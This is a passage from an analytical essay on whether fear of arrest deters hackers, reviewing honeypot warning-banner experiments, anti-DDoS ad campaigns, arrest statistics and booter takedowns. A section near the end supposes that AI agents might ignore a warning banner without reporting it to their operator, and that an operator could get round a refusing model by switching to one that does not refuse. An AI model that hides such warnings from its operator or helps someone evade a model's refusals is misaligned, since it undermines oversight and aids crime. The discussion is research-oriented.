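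Sobesto's data give at most a hint that more skilled attackers are more cautious. Sobesto scored the attackers' skill on ten criteria, and the average was 5.4 overall and 6.3 among those who hid their actions. But hiding was itself one of the criteria, so those attackers would have averaged about 5.8 even if hiding had no connection with the other nine. That leaves a gap of half a point among about 23 people.

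Attackers take some precautions automatically. *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things* (Vetterl, 2020) reports 3,795 intrusions into honeypots on the same American university's network in 2018 and 2019. Intruders deleted the computer's record of past commands in 999 of them, but only 176 of the 3,795 involved anyone pressing keys, so scripts must have done most of the deleting. Once someone writes that precaution into a script, everyone who copies the script takes it, whether or not they fear being caught.

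Studies of attackers' motives are a little more informative. According to Howell and colleagues, Kigerl found in 2014 that spammers take extra precautions when they feel their identity is at risk, as restrictive deterrence predicts. Chan and Yao found in 2005 that people who hack for the sake of hacking are harder to deter than others. Howell and colleagues also cite work by Taylor and by Yar suggesting that computer crime carries little stigma. If so, hackers escape much of the informal punishment that Nagin emphasises.

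### The warning-banner experiments

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known attempt to test fear directly. Its honeypots rejected between 150 and 200 password guesses, accepted the next one, and let the intruder come and go for 30 days. Randomly chosen honeypots displayed a standard banner at login, warning that unauthorised access was prohibited, that the university monitored the system, and that offenders faced criminal and civil penalties. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions in 2011, and with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions over the following winter.

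The banner shortened intruders' visits. According to Vetterl's summary of the results, an intruder's first visit ended at more than twice the usual rate, and visits in general ended at a rate 29% higher. If visits end at a steady rate, the 29% increase makes the average visit about 22% shorter. The banner did not reduce how often intruders came back, and almost the same proportion left within five seconds with and without it.

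Maimon and colleagues took this as evidence of restrictive deterrence. They also found that the effect on repeat visits was weaker on computers with a fast internet connection. That fits the break-even calculation, because a fast connection is more useful for launching attacks, so the gain is larger and the same warning should put off fewer people. Sobesto's figures support the claim that fast connections are more useful for attacks. Sobesto classed 78% of the attacks that intruders launched from honeypots with fast connections as destructive, compared with 38% of those from slow ones.

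Two later experiments at Maryland recorded what intruders typed. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* that a surveillance notice made intruders less likely to enter any commands during longer first visits. The researchers called this modest support for restrictive deterrence. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017) found in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* that a banner made intruders with ordinary accounts less likely to explore the computer or change file permissions. It made no difference to intruders with administrator rights, who can do almost anything on a computer.

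That result is awkward for the fear view, because the intruders who most need to be restrained are those who can do the most damage. However, administrator rights are a poor measure of ability in a honeypot, where they probably depended on which account name the intruder guessed. The effect was also confined to a minority, since most of the intruders had administrator rights, as Steinmetz (2017) notes in *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research*. This may be why the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the study lists as a key finding that the banner had no statistically significant effect on either kind of command.

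The wording of a warning may matter more than the threat in it. Hattie Jones set up 295 honeypots on a Chinese university's network and used three banners, which were an appeal to the intruder's conscience, a legal threat and a vague threat. The appeal to conscience reduced the number of commands intruders entered, and both threats increased it. Howell and colleagues then used the same data to test whether threatened intruders checked their surroundings sooner. Among those who saw the legal threat, 70% checked with their first or second command, against 66% of those who saw no banner. The researchers made 36 such comparisons and found one statistically significant difference, when chance would produce about two.

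The sample probably hides some of the effect. It covers only the 478 intrusions in which someone entered a command, so it leaves out anyone who read the warning and left without typing. Only 81 of the 478 came from computers with the appeal to conscience, compared with 130 to 135 for each of the other conditions. If the researchers used all four conditions about equally often, the lower count fits Jones's finding that the appeal worked. Some intruders may also have been unable to read the banners.

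### Whether anyone read the banners

All of these interpretations assume that a person saw the message. When the 2014 results came out, Maimon told Roberts (2014), in *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*, "These are people committing crimes, sitting in front of a computer." Other criminologists doubted this. Steinmetz objected that the Maryland design could not distinguish people from automated programs, or one criminal from several using the same tools. Bossler (2017), in *Need for Debate on the Implications of Honeypot Data for Restrictive Deterrence*, argued that most attacks are automated and that honeypots therefore measure scripts.

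Vetterl tested the objection by repeating the experiment for a year with 410 computers and adding a third group. Some computers displayed the legal warning, some displayed no message, and the new group displayed Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text, cut to exactly the same length as the warning. If intruders shortened their visits because they feared prosecution, the filler text should have had no effect.

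| Rate at which visits ended, compared with no message | Legal warning, Maimon and colleagues | Legal warning, Vetterl | Nonsense text, Vetterl |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visits | more than 2 times | 1.16 times | 1.06 times |
| All visits | 1.29 times | 1.38 times | 1.50 times |

None of Vetterl's four figures is statistically significant, and Vetterl concludes that warning banners have no deterrent effect. The evidence for this is strong for first visits. The published p-value implies that the true figure for the legal warning is probably between 0.9 and 1.5, which rules out the doubling that Maimon and colleagues found. For all visits the range is about 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with both the original 29% and no effect. The stronger evidence against deterrence is in the last column, where nonsense text shortened visits at least as much as the threat of prison did. Even if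 the original effect was real, there is therefore little reason to think that fear caused it.

A script may disconnect after a long banner for a simple mechanical reason. After guessing a password, it searches the computer's reply for a prompt, the symbol that shows the computer is ready for a command. Mirai, a program that hijacks household devices and whose source code leaked, searches the whole reply, 256 characters at a time, for symbols such as "$" and "#". But many scripts read only a fixed number of characters. One that stopped partway through a 609-character banner would find no prompt and disconnect. In the data, this would look the same as an intruder who was scared off.

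The length of visits also suggests that few people were reading the warning. In Vetterl's experiment, about two thirds of first visits lasted no more than five seconds, but the warning is nearly 90 words long and takes most people about 20 seconds to read. Stockman and colleagues repeated the banner experiment over 25 days with a different honeypot design and found that visits averaged about 15 seconds with a banner and 24 without. That difference is roughly twice its standard error, so it only just stands out from chance.

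Vetterl also measured the number of people more directly, using 50 addresses at the University of Cambridge. Anyone who guessed a valid password had to type the digit 5 to go further. Over a year the computers received 23.3 million connections, and 78,493 of them reached this step. Intruders typed the digit 99 times. Vetterl then invited those 99 to take a survey that included questions about their views on law enforcement. Four opened the link and none finished the survey, so it provided no information about what the intruders feared.

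Automation may have increased since 2011, which is one defence of the original study. Sobesto's records show people making typing mistakes and changing passwords by hand in 2010. But the 39 attackers each produced several sessions over five and a half months. If the 2011 intruders were similar, most of the 1,058 intrusions came from scripts or from a few dozen people returning repeatedly. In either case, the sample includes far fewer people than intrusions, and a few unusual individuals could account for the result.

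In a larger experiment in Sobesto's dissertation, surveillance appeared to deter attackers only because of one unusual honeypot. Between April 2012 and October 2013, 2,914 honeypots displayed a surveillance banner, visible monitoring software, both or neither, and Sobesto counted the attacks that intruders launched from them against other people's computers. The unmonitored group produced 38.7 attacks per 100 honeypots, and the three monitored groups produced between 12.4 and 17.0. But 183 of the 611 attacks came from a single unmonitored honeypot, and without it the unmonitored rate falls to 13.0 and the effect disappears. All 180 attempts to flood a target with traffic came from monitored honeypots, the opposite of what deterrence would produce.

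Counting computers instead of attacks avoids this problem, and it makes the banners look slightly more effective than Sobesto's analysis does. Intruders launched at least one attack from 35 of the 1,510 honeypots with a banner (2.3%), compared with 51 of the 1,404 without one (3.6%). If banners had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly one time in 25. This is weak evidence, because Sobesto ran dozens of tests and did not include a banner of nonsense text for comparison, but it is the best remaining sign in the honeypot data that a warning might reduce harm to others.

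A separate set of 245 attacks gave a similar hint. Intruders launched almost as many from computers with a warning banner (121) as from those without one (124), but Sobesto classed only 54% of the attacks from computers with a banner as destructive, against 77% of the rest. This is the pattern we would expect from restrictive deterrence. However, Sobesto's test treats every attack as a separate decision, and a few intruders who launched many attacks could have produced the difference.

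### What an empty university computer can show

If a future experiment excluded every script and still found that the banner worked, it would show that some people prefer to avoid a computer whose owner is watching when they lose almost nothing by leaving. Intruders never entered a command on about a third of Sobesto's 2,914 honeypots, and Sobesto suggests that they had broken into more computers than they needed. Someone with a hundred stolen machines can abandon the one with the warning and use the next. This displacement wouldn't reduce the total number of attacks.

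The stakes were also tiny, because the honeypots held no card numbers or company records and were useful mostly for attacking someone else. A gang considering whether to extort a hospital stands to gain a thousand times more and faces a different kind of risk. Such gangs are also unlikely to appear in these experiments, because they have little reason to try 150 passwords on a random university computer. In Vetterl's replication, 38% of the honeypots ended up with a password beginning with "1" or "a", a sign that the intruders were working through alphabetical lists.

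Capable attackers also have a reason to avoid honeypots, which exist to record their methods. Vetterl showed that anyone can recognise the simpler kinds, which only imitate a computer, by sending a single packet of data after connecting, and found 7,605 of them across the internet this way. The Maryland honeypots were real systems, which are harder to spot. Still, the most careful attackers are the most likely to notice something odd and leave, so honeypots tend to miss the people whose caution matters most to the fear view.

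### Warnings to people who are searching for an attack

Search advertisements reach people before they have attacked anyone. Between December 2017 and June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid Google to show messages such as "DDoS is illegal" to people in Britain whose searches suggested an interest in distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues found that the number of these attacks had been growing in Britain but levelled off during the campaign. They found no such change in France, Germany, the Netherlands or the United States.

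This evidence is better than that from the banner experiments because it concerns actual attacks and includes other countries for comparison. But it covers only one campaign in one country, and something else happening in Britain at the same time could have caused the change. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime*, call the result promising but say it needs replication.

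Moneva and colleagues then tested which message works best. With the Dutch police and a video-gaming company, they ran four advertisements for 14 weeks in early 2021, aimed at people under 35 who searched for any of 123 terms such as "how to DDoS". Google showed the advertisements about 71,000 times, and people clicked 4,457 times. When the advertisements appeared at the top of the results, 9.3% of viewers clicked on "DDoS ruins it for everyone", 7.6% on "A DDoS attack is illegal", 7.0% on an invitation to learn about the effects of attacks on gaming, and 5.4% on "Play fair; losers do DDoS".

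The researchers conclude from the clicks that a social message may be a better way to engage potential offenders than a threat, but clicks don't show whether anyone gave up an attack. They miss people who read that the attack is illegal, got worried and closed the browser, and they include people who clicked out of irritation. The pages behind the advertisements can't have changed many minds, since about 85% of visitors left immediately and the rest stayed for an average of 17 seconds. If the campaign had any effect, it probably came from the few words in the advertisements.

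*What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a review by the Dutch research institute NSCR, describes another test on people who had not yet committed themselves. Researchers set up a fake website offering barely legal pornography, and a deterrent message halved the number of visits. Like the British campaign, this suggests that warnings can work on people who are still only curious and have something to lose, though visiting such a site isn't hacking.

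Booter customers fit that description. Suppose a teenager gets $20 of satisfaction from knocking a rival out of a game, pays $15 for the service, and would suffer the equivalent of $5,000 if the police came to the house. He breaks even if the chance of that visit is 0.1%. If he has never thought about the police, he may put the chance at zero, and an advertisement that makes him think it is 0.2% would deter him. The same advertisement would not deter the gang whose break-even probability is 9%.

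Fear may not be the reason, though. Moneva and colleagues point out that many people who start experimenting with these attacks don't know that they are illegal, and neither do the people around them. Some of those who stop when they find out will be afraid of punishment, and others will not want to break the law. Both are good results for the police, but only the people who stop out of fear are evidence that the risk of being caught restrains attackers. The British and Dutch campaigns provide no way to separate the two groups.

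### When an AI agent reads the warning

The Maryland experiments and Vetterl's replication all took place before 2020, so their automated intruders were simple scripts. Unlike those scripts, an AI agent built on a language model can understand the warning banner, but the warning can deter only if it affects the decisions of the person who sent the agent.

Suppose an operator sends agents into 1,000 computers, 100 of which display a warning. If the operator had told the agents to leave any computer whose owner seems to be watching, they would skip those 100. The operator would have made this cautious decision once, in advance, much as the author of a script decides to delete the record of commands. This would be restrictive deterrence, but it would hinder the operator little, because the agents can find 100 replacements without taking any of the operator's time. If the operator gave no such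 instruction, the agents might carry on without reporting the warning, and the operator, the only person it could frighten, would never see it.

An agent could also stop because of its training. Some AI companies train their models to refuse to help with crime, and a notice prohibiting access is clear evidence that the operator has no permission to be there. In a honeypot's records, a refusal would look the same as an intruder leaving out of fear. But the operator would be no more cautious than before, and could get round the refusal by switching to a model that doesn't refuse.

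Old ways of telling people from machines also stop working. Vetterl's request to type the digit 5 defeated scripts because they weren't written to handle a question, but a language model can answer it easily. Typing speed may still help, since people need time to read and think, although an operator can tell an agent to slow down.

A useful experiment would keep Vetterl's three conditions and add a message of the same length that makes sense but contains no threat, such as a notice about maintenance. If agents left after the legal warning but not after the maintenance notice, they must have responded to the warning's meaning, because of either their instructions or their training. Finding out whether the operator heard about the warning is harder. One way would be to include a web address that an agent has no reason to open but a worried person might, and count the visits. There would probably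 be few, since only four of the 99 intruders who passed the test in Vetterl's survey opened the link.

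## What arrests, prosecutions and takedowns have changed

The break-even calculation used invented values for p, the chance that an attack leads to punishment. Police and court records give a rough idea of the real value, and studies of police operations show whether attacks fall when the police act. Attacks may fall because people fear punishment, but they can also fall without any deterrence, because an attacker is in prison or a booter has lost the website where it takes orders.

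### How often an attack leads to arrest

The best-known American estimate of how often computer crime leads to arrest comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report for the think tank Third Way. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues compared arrests in 2016 with victims' complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They counted 581 arrests by state and local police and 251 by the Secret Service, and assumed that the FBI had made about as many as in the two previous years, when it reported 105 and 49. That comes to roughly 900 arrests for 298,728 complaints, or 0.31%. Only about one victim in six reports a crime, so they thought the true rate might be closer to 0.05%.

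The arrests in that fraction were mostly for hacking, while the complaints cover online crime of all sorts. Complaints about identity theft, personal data breaches, ransomware and other malware came to about 50,000, and dividing the same arrests by those gives 1.8%. The arrest count is also incomplete, since it covers only 6,849 state and local agencies. But not every arrest leads to a conviction, and the FBI obtained only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it had built on the complaints.

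British figures are about as low. ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* reports a law firm's finding that there were 57 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main hacking law, against 17,600 recorded offences, or 0.32%. *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* gives a charge rate about twenty times as high, 6.3%, for crimes with a victim, excluding fraud and computer misuse.

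These figures are not reliable to two decimal places. For 2018, the same law firm counted 65 successful prosecutions for hacking, while The Register (2019) found 45 convictions in government data. In December 2025, a member of parliament asked how many cyber criminals the courts had tried and convicted. The minister answered that no offence is legally defined as "cyber crime" and pointed to the general statistics (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2025). The Crown Prosecution Service counted 992 Computer Misuse Act offences between April 2020 and March 2025, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. That is nearly 200 a year, compared with 422 prosecutions in the whole decade that The Register examined, but it may not be an increase because one defendant can face several charges.

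All these rates are per offence, but an attacker cares about the risk over a whole career. If each attack carries an independent 0.31% chance of arrest, someone who carries out 100 attacks has a 27% chance of being arrested. At 0.05%, the chance is 5%. The risk also varies widely between cases. The law firm thought British police concentrated on large attacks that threaten national security and missed smaller cases. The fear view assumes roughly this pattern. But none of these records gives a separate rate for conspicuous attacks, so the 30% in the gang's case remains a guess.

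The arrest rate has probably fallen since 2016. *How the Economics of Cybersecurity Favor Attackers* (Sridhar and Cilluffo) puts reports to the FBI's centre at 850,000 in 2023. Keeping the rate at 0.31% would have taken about 2,600 arrests that year. Third Way's *The need for better metrics on cybercrime*, written after the 2018 figures came out, still put arrests at under 1% of incidents and warned that the data were incomplete. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that recorded fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales rose 88% in five years, while the number of police staff working on them rose 31%. Each full-time employee now handles an average of 448 offences, which implies about 312 five years earlier. The erosion view predicts this dilution, and most of it happened before AI agents could run an attack. Fraud dominates these numbers,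 so they are weak evidence about break-ins.

### Who gets caught, and how long it takes

The Cambridge Computer Crime Database lists people whom British police have arrested, charged or prosecuted since 2010. *Inside out* (Hutchings and Collier, 2019) analysed its 736 entries up to the end of 2018, about 82 a year. Removing acquittals and dropped charges left 702 cases. The people in them were aged 14 to 69, with an average age of 32, and 82% were men. Only 46% of the offences needed particular technical skill. Fraud and money laundering accounted for 288 cases, and flooding attacks for 53.

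About a quarter of the cases with a known setting involved people misusing a computer at work, and police officers and staff were the largest group among them. That group has since grown. Williamson (2025), in *Police 100 Times More Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted*, found from the same database that police officers and staff made up 42% of the people convicted of cybercrime in 2024. Most of them had probably used accounts in their own names to look up records they had no work reason to read. Investigators can identify such a person by checking a log, which is much easier than tracing a ransomware gang.

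So the database describes the attackers who are easy to catch. It draws on news reports and police press releases and, as Hutchings explains in *Cambridge Computer Crime Database*, leaves out people arrested in Britain for extradition elsewhere, who probably include some of the most serious offenders. Only 23% of the cases had an international element, such as a foreign accomplice or victim. Two thirds involved at least one co-offender. That fits the earlier argument that accomplices expose each other, but it may mean only that most cybercriminals outside the workplace have partners.

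The share of offenders sent to prison depends on which cases are counted. Among people in the Cambridge data whose sentence was known, 60% went to prison, for an average of 3.6 years. Only nine of the 45 people convicted under the Computer Misuse Act in 2018 went to prison. The Cambridge figure includes fraud and laundering cases, which courts often punish more heavily, and serious cases are more likely to reach the newspapers.

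The capable attackers whom police catch are often young and live in countries that cooperate with each other. In August 2026 Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, a group that hid malicious code in widely shared software. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, had learned the younger man's identity in June and had been in contact with him since.

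Other cases took far longer. British police arrested two alleged members of the extortion gang Scattered Spider in July 2025. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), one of them had given anonymous interviews after the gang's attacks on Las Vegas casinos 22 months earlier. The other faces charges over an attack on London's transport authority in August 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that American prosecutors link him to more than 120 break-ins and $115 million in ransoms. If the allegations are true, he was arrested once in about 120 attacks, or 0.8% of the time. CyberScoop describes investigators as pleased by the arrest but exasperated by the delays.

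The year or two that police take to act makes AI agents more valuable to a gang, because agents working in parallel can carry out more attacks in that time.

### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough measurement of a police operation. It examines the campaign against booters that began in December 2022. On 14 December the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then working. Police in the United States charged six people, and police in Britain arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more addresses, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost an address in December. The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters that showed customers a warning after they registered, and its officers replied on forums to users who asked for attack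 tools.

Some of the researchers had worked with the police before the seizures, testing booters every week and ranking them by size. The police then redirected all visitors to the seized addresses to a page that the researchers ran, which logged 20.7 million requests. The researchers measured attacks using two networks of honeypots (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts from customers of the security firm Netscout, and the totals that 207 booters published on their own sites. The honeypots imitate the misconfigured machines that booters misuse. An attacker sends such a machine a small request that appears to come from the victim, and the machine sends the victim a much larger reply. Most booters sell this kind of attack, which uses the UDP internet protocol.

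Attacks usually dip around Christmas, so simply comparing December with January would mislead. Vu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to two years of weekly counts, with terms for the trend, the month, each wave of seizures, and Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. The figures below are their published coefficients converted into percentages.

| Data | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Modelled effect of the seizures (95% range) | Modelled effect of Christmas 2021 |
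|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% (−62% to −3%) | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% (−63% to −13%) | +24% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% (−26% to −4%) | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% (−20% to −5%) | −9% |

Vu and colleagues report that attacks fell by 20–40% after the December wave, for at most about six weeks. The numbers then recovered, and in the Hopscotch data they exceeded their earlier level. The wave of May 2023 had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources. The December seizures also had no noticeable effect on attacks that use the other main protocol, TCP. Such attacks are less typical of booters.

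The last column is a reason for caution, because attacks in the Hopscotch and Netscout data dropped about as much at Christmas 2021, with no police action. The other two sources show no significant Christmas effect that year, and all four show a fall in December 2022, so the seizures probably reduced attacks. But the researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound. They also chose the length of the period partly by testing which lengths fitted the data, which tends to make an effect look stronger.

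Many of the seized booters returned quickly, but with much less traffic. Of the 48 seized in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, usually under almost the same name. All 11 seized in May returned, with a median of 42 hours. The nine that lost addresses in both waves took about an hour to get a new site online after registering its address. Traffic to the new sites was 80–90% lower than to the old ones.

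That fits poorly with the idea that automation will undo takedowns. Collier and colleagues recommended making operators repeat tedious setup work. An AI agent could do that work, but when rebuilding takes only an hour, it would save little time. The operators couldn't rebuild their audience. A major directory of booters closed after the December seizures and search engines had largely stopped listing booters, so customers who weren't in the right chat channels had trouble finding the new address.

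Attacks still recovered within six weeks, mostly through small new services. The two biggest booters, which together claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves of seizures but grew only in line with their earlier trend. About a quarter of the visitors to the researchers' page tried more than one seized booter, which suggests that many customers already knew of alternatives. Some customers didn't notice the seizures, and resellers' programs kept sending attack orders to the closed sites for months.

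### Fear, prison or a missing website

The booter data let us roughly separate the causes. Police arrested seven people around the first wave. If each ran a different booter, arrests explain at most seven of the 23 that never returned, and the operators of the other 16 or more chose not to continue. Some of these operators were afraid. One wrote the day after the seizures that the business was risky and that more police action was coming. Two advertised their source code or looked for freelance work. But most disappeared, and an operator who makes little money may decide that starting again isn't worth the trouble, which would fit the cost view.

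The large booters that police left alone didn't shrink after the seizures, which suggests that fear didn't spread beyond the operators who lost their sites. This isn't conclusive, because customers arriving from the seized sites could have replaced others who were scared off. Several booters did close voluntarily, but they did so in the weeks before the first wave, too early for the seizures to have been the reason.

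Customers also took few precautions. Only 2.3% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy, a service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. Hiding an address takes a few minutes, so people who expected the police to care would presumably have done it more often. However, on an online forum popular with novices, the researchers found a small number of posts about the risk of arrest, whereas five years earlier users had mostly mocked the police for lacking skill. The share of users who claimed that booters were legal had also shrunk, which could reduce attacks even if nobody feared arrest.

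Enforcement seems to have modestly deterred operators who were close to giving up anyway. The May seizures hit the people who had come back after December, and none of them quit.

The police have since focused more on customers. In April 2026, 21 countries took down 53 web addresses as part of the same campaign, Operation PowerOFF. Police arrested four people, issued 25 search warrants and obtained databases containing more than three million accounts, according to The Hacker News, which quotes the European police agency Europol. Police also began sending warning emails and letters to over 75,000 users.

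Unlike an advertisement, a letter shows the recipient that the police know who they are. The teenager in the earlier example breaks even if the chance of a police visit is 0.1%. Twenty-five warrants among 75,000 users is 0.03%, and some of the warrants may have been for operators, so a teenager who knew the true odds would carry on. The letter deters him only if he thinks his own odds have risen. Whether letters do deter people is unknown, because the study by Vu and colleagues covers attacks only up to June 2023. The study did find that the apparent effect of the British search advertisements of 2018 vanished soon after the advertisements stopped.

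### A treaty and a life sentence

*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang, 2017) examines a legal threat that reached far more people than a single takedown. The Convention on Cybercrime is a 2001 treaty whose members agree to outlaw computer crimes and help each other investigate them. Countries began enforcing it at different times, so the researchers could compare flooding attacks on victims in 106 countries between 2004 and 2008. Enforcement reduced the attacks by at least 11.8%.

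The effect did not appear in countries that enforced the treaty but opted out of its provisions on international cooperation. This suggests that attackers responded to a higher chance of being traced across borders rather than to the existence of a law, and that certainty again mattered more than severity. This is the section's strongest evidence that legal risk changes behaviour. However, Hui and colleagues also found signs that attacks shifted towards countries that did not enforce the treaty, so the worldwide reduction was smaller than 11.8%. Countries that join a treaty may also improve their defences around the same time, which would look like deterrence in the data.

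Isak Ladegaard's *We Know Where You Are, What You Are Doing and We Will Catch You* (2018) tested the effect of a highly publicized prosecution by tracking sales on online drug markets around the trial of Ross Ulbricht. Ulbricht founded Silk Road, the first large market of this kind, and received a life sentence in 2015. If anything, trade rose after the sentence, whereas deterrence predicts a fall.

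I think ordinary dealers learned a lot from one founder's life sentence about how severe punishment could be, but almost nothing about their own chance of arrest. That seems a better reading of the evidence than that drug dealers don't fear the police. Potential customers also learned from news coverage that such markets existed. Selling drugs by post differs from breaking into computers, but a hacker reading about someone else's long sentence is in much the same position as those dealers.

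### Safe havens and new names

Many of the most capable attackers live where these operations can't reach them. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by a company that monitors criminal forums, argues that Russia has moved from tolerating its cybercriminals to managing them, and that their protection now depends on how useful they are to the state.

Recorded Future's main evidence is how Russia responded to Operation Endgame, a series of European-led actions since May 2024 against the malware and services that ransomware gangs rely on. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized servers and funds from Cryptex and two other services accused of laundering criminals' money. About a week later Russian investigators announced that they had detained nearly 100 people and seized $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future thinks the investigators could hardly have prepared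 such a large case so quickly. It thinks they had already been watching the services and acted only when foreign pressure made protecting them a liability.

Russia treated the gangs differently. German police named several alleged leaders of Conti and Trickbot, two linked groups behind many ransomware attacks, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against them. Leaked chats suggest that some members supplied information to Russian intelligence, though they could have been exaggerating their connections. Russian courts gave members of another gang, REvil, suspended sentences. Recorded Future says it treats such events as indicators, not proof.

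Conditional protection still makes gangs somewhat cautious. After a REvil-related arrest in Russia in November 2023, members of the gang Black Basta wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and other data they had shared with the arrested person. Established gangs now advertise less openly for affiliates, and some demand a deposit of about $5,000 from newcomers to keep out police and swindlers. Many forbid attacks on Russia's allies as well as on Russia and its neighbours. These are examples of restrictive deterrence, since the gangs became more careful but carried on attacking. Recorded Future counted at least 21 new affiliate programmes between May 2024 and the publication of its report.

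One forum user argued that the risk of decades in prison made lawful work more attractive for anyone just starting out. Others replied that no lawful job in their country paid as well. Both sides were arguing about c, which includes the lawful wages an attacker gives up. A police operation in the Netherlands does not raise wages in a poor Russian town.

People imprisoned abroad may also serve less time than the judge intended. The United States released Vladislav Klyushin and Roman Seleznev, two convicted Russian hackers, in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, and the money launderer Alexander Vinnik in February 2025. Recorded Future suggests that Klyushin's contracts with the Kremlin and Seleznev's father, a member of parliament, help explain why Russia wanted them back. For people with such connections, S is smaller than the sentence they receive, so their break-even probability is higher.

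Attackers are most exposed to arrest when they travel. Japan detained a suspected member of the Qilin gang in May 2026 and sent him to Germany, and an alleged Iranian state hacker was extradited to the United States that autumn, which SecurityWeek called a rare move. A few such cases won't drive attackers out of safe havens, but they do make it unsafe to leave, which matters to someone who has earned millions and would like to spend them abroad.

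Gangs and their suppliers also survive by changing names. Vu and colleagues note that the ransomware gang LockBit resurfaced a week after an international operation against it. The sellers of Lumma, a program that steals passwords, lost their servers in May 2025 but kept selling in private and were advertising openly again by the end of August. In April 2025, Russia arrested two executives of the hosting company Aeza, apparently because it had hosted a drug market. Rival hosts then advertised to Aeza's customers, and Aeza later moved part of its network to firms in Serbia and Britain. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that investigators in the Netherlands arrested two men whose companies had taken over the network of an internet provider under European sanctions. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, an English-speaking group, as a probable merger of three earlier gangs.

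Attackers can easily replace their servers after a takedown, with or without AI, but getting people to trust a new name takes longer. After Operation Endgame, forum users warned each other against buying malware from well-known sellers, because the police had gone after Lumma's customers too. Takedowns therefore do lasting damage to criminal businesses that depend on customers or partners. An attacker who uses AI agents instead of affiliates and rented tools has fewer such relationships for the police to damage.

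### After a conviction

General deterrence is hard to measure, but specific deterrence should be simpler because it concerns only whether punished attackers attack again. On 15 September 2026 Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old man from Amsterdam on suspicion of playing a role in ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands money for it. Police didn't name him. *Amsterdam man arrested over links to ShinyHunters hacking group* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that sources identified him to the broadcaster NOS as a man sentenced to four years in 2023 for extortion and money laundering. KSL's *Dutch 'reformed hacker' arrested in ShinyHunters investigation, police and boss say* adds that international media had covered his move from crime to a career in computer security.

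He has not been convicted of anything in the new case. If the accusation is true, neither prison nor a good lawful job kept him from returning to crime, though the job should have given him more to lose. He was also free less than four years after he was sentenced, so any protection the public got from his imprisonment was brief.

One case can't show that punishment fails, because reporters write about the former hacker whom police arrest again and not about the ones who stay in their jobs. The Cambridge data can't show that it works either. Hutchings and Collier mention only "the few repeat offenders" among their 702 cases, but a low arrest rate also hides repeat offending. If 500 people left prison, half of them returned to hacking and police caught 5% of those, the records would show about 12 repeat offenders. If only a tenth returned, the records would show two or three. Either number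 would count as few, and the time people spent in prison would lower it further.

A seizure without an arrest can also test deterrence. In July 2024 police seized a server holding about $36 million in cryptocurrency that they connect with the man accused of the attack on London's transport authority. Prosecutors allege that he moved $8.4 million of it to another wallet during the seizure, and that the attack took place the following month. If so, even a loss that large didn't stop him for long. About half of the booters returned after losing their sites, but only those that returned left any evidence of what their operators did next.

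Removing one person may not stop a group either. According to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026), ShinyHunters claimed to have broken into the FBI's recruitment website the week after the arrest in Amsterdam. The claim was unverified, and the police had not yet announced the arrest, so the group may not have known about it.

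## Whether publicity restrains capable groups or rewards them

Besides arrest, a capable gang that carries out a conspicuous attack risks losing its servers, its partners and the tolerance of the country where it lives. The break-even calculation simply assumed that such attacks are much riskier than ordinary ones. The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on that assumption, because it suddenly drew great attention to ransomware at a time when several firms were already counting victims.

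### The pipeline attack and the week after it

On 7 May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to suspend 5,500 miles of pipeline between Texas and New York. The FBI blamed DarkSide, a gang that rented its extortion software to affiliates. According to ITPro's *Ransomware operators in turmoil after Colonial Pipeline backlash*, DarkSide publicly expressed regret and insisted that it only wanted money. Colonial paid the gang nearly $5 million, according to press reports that the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Elliptic corroborated.

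On 13 May DarkSide's operators told their affiliates that they were closing, in a note that Intel 471 (2021), a company that monitors criminal forums, obtained. The operators wrote that they had lost their blog, their payment server and the servers holding stolen files, and that someone had moved the payment server's funds to an unknown account. Their hosting company would say only that it had acted at the request of the authorities. The operators promised affiliates tools to unlock the computers of victims who hadn't paid, and blamed "the pressure from the US" for the closure.

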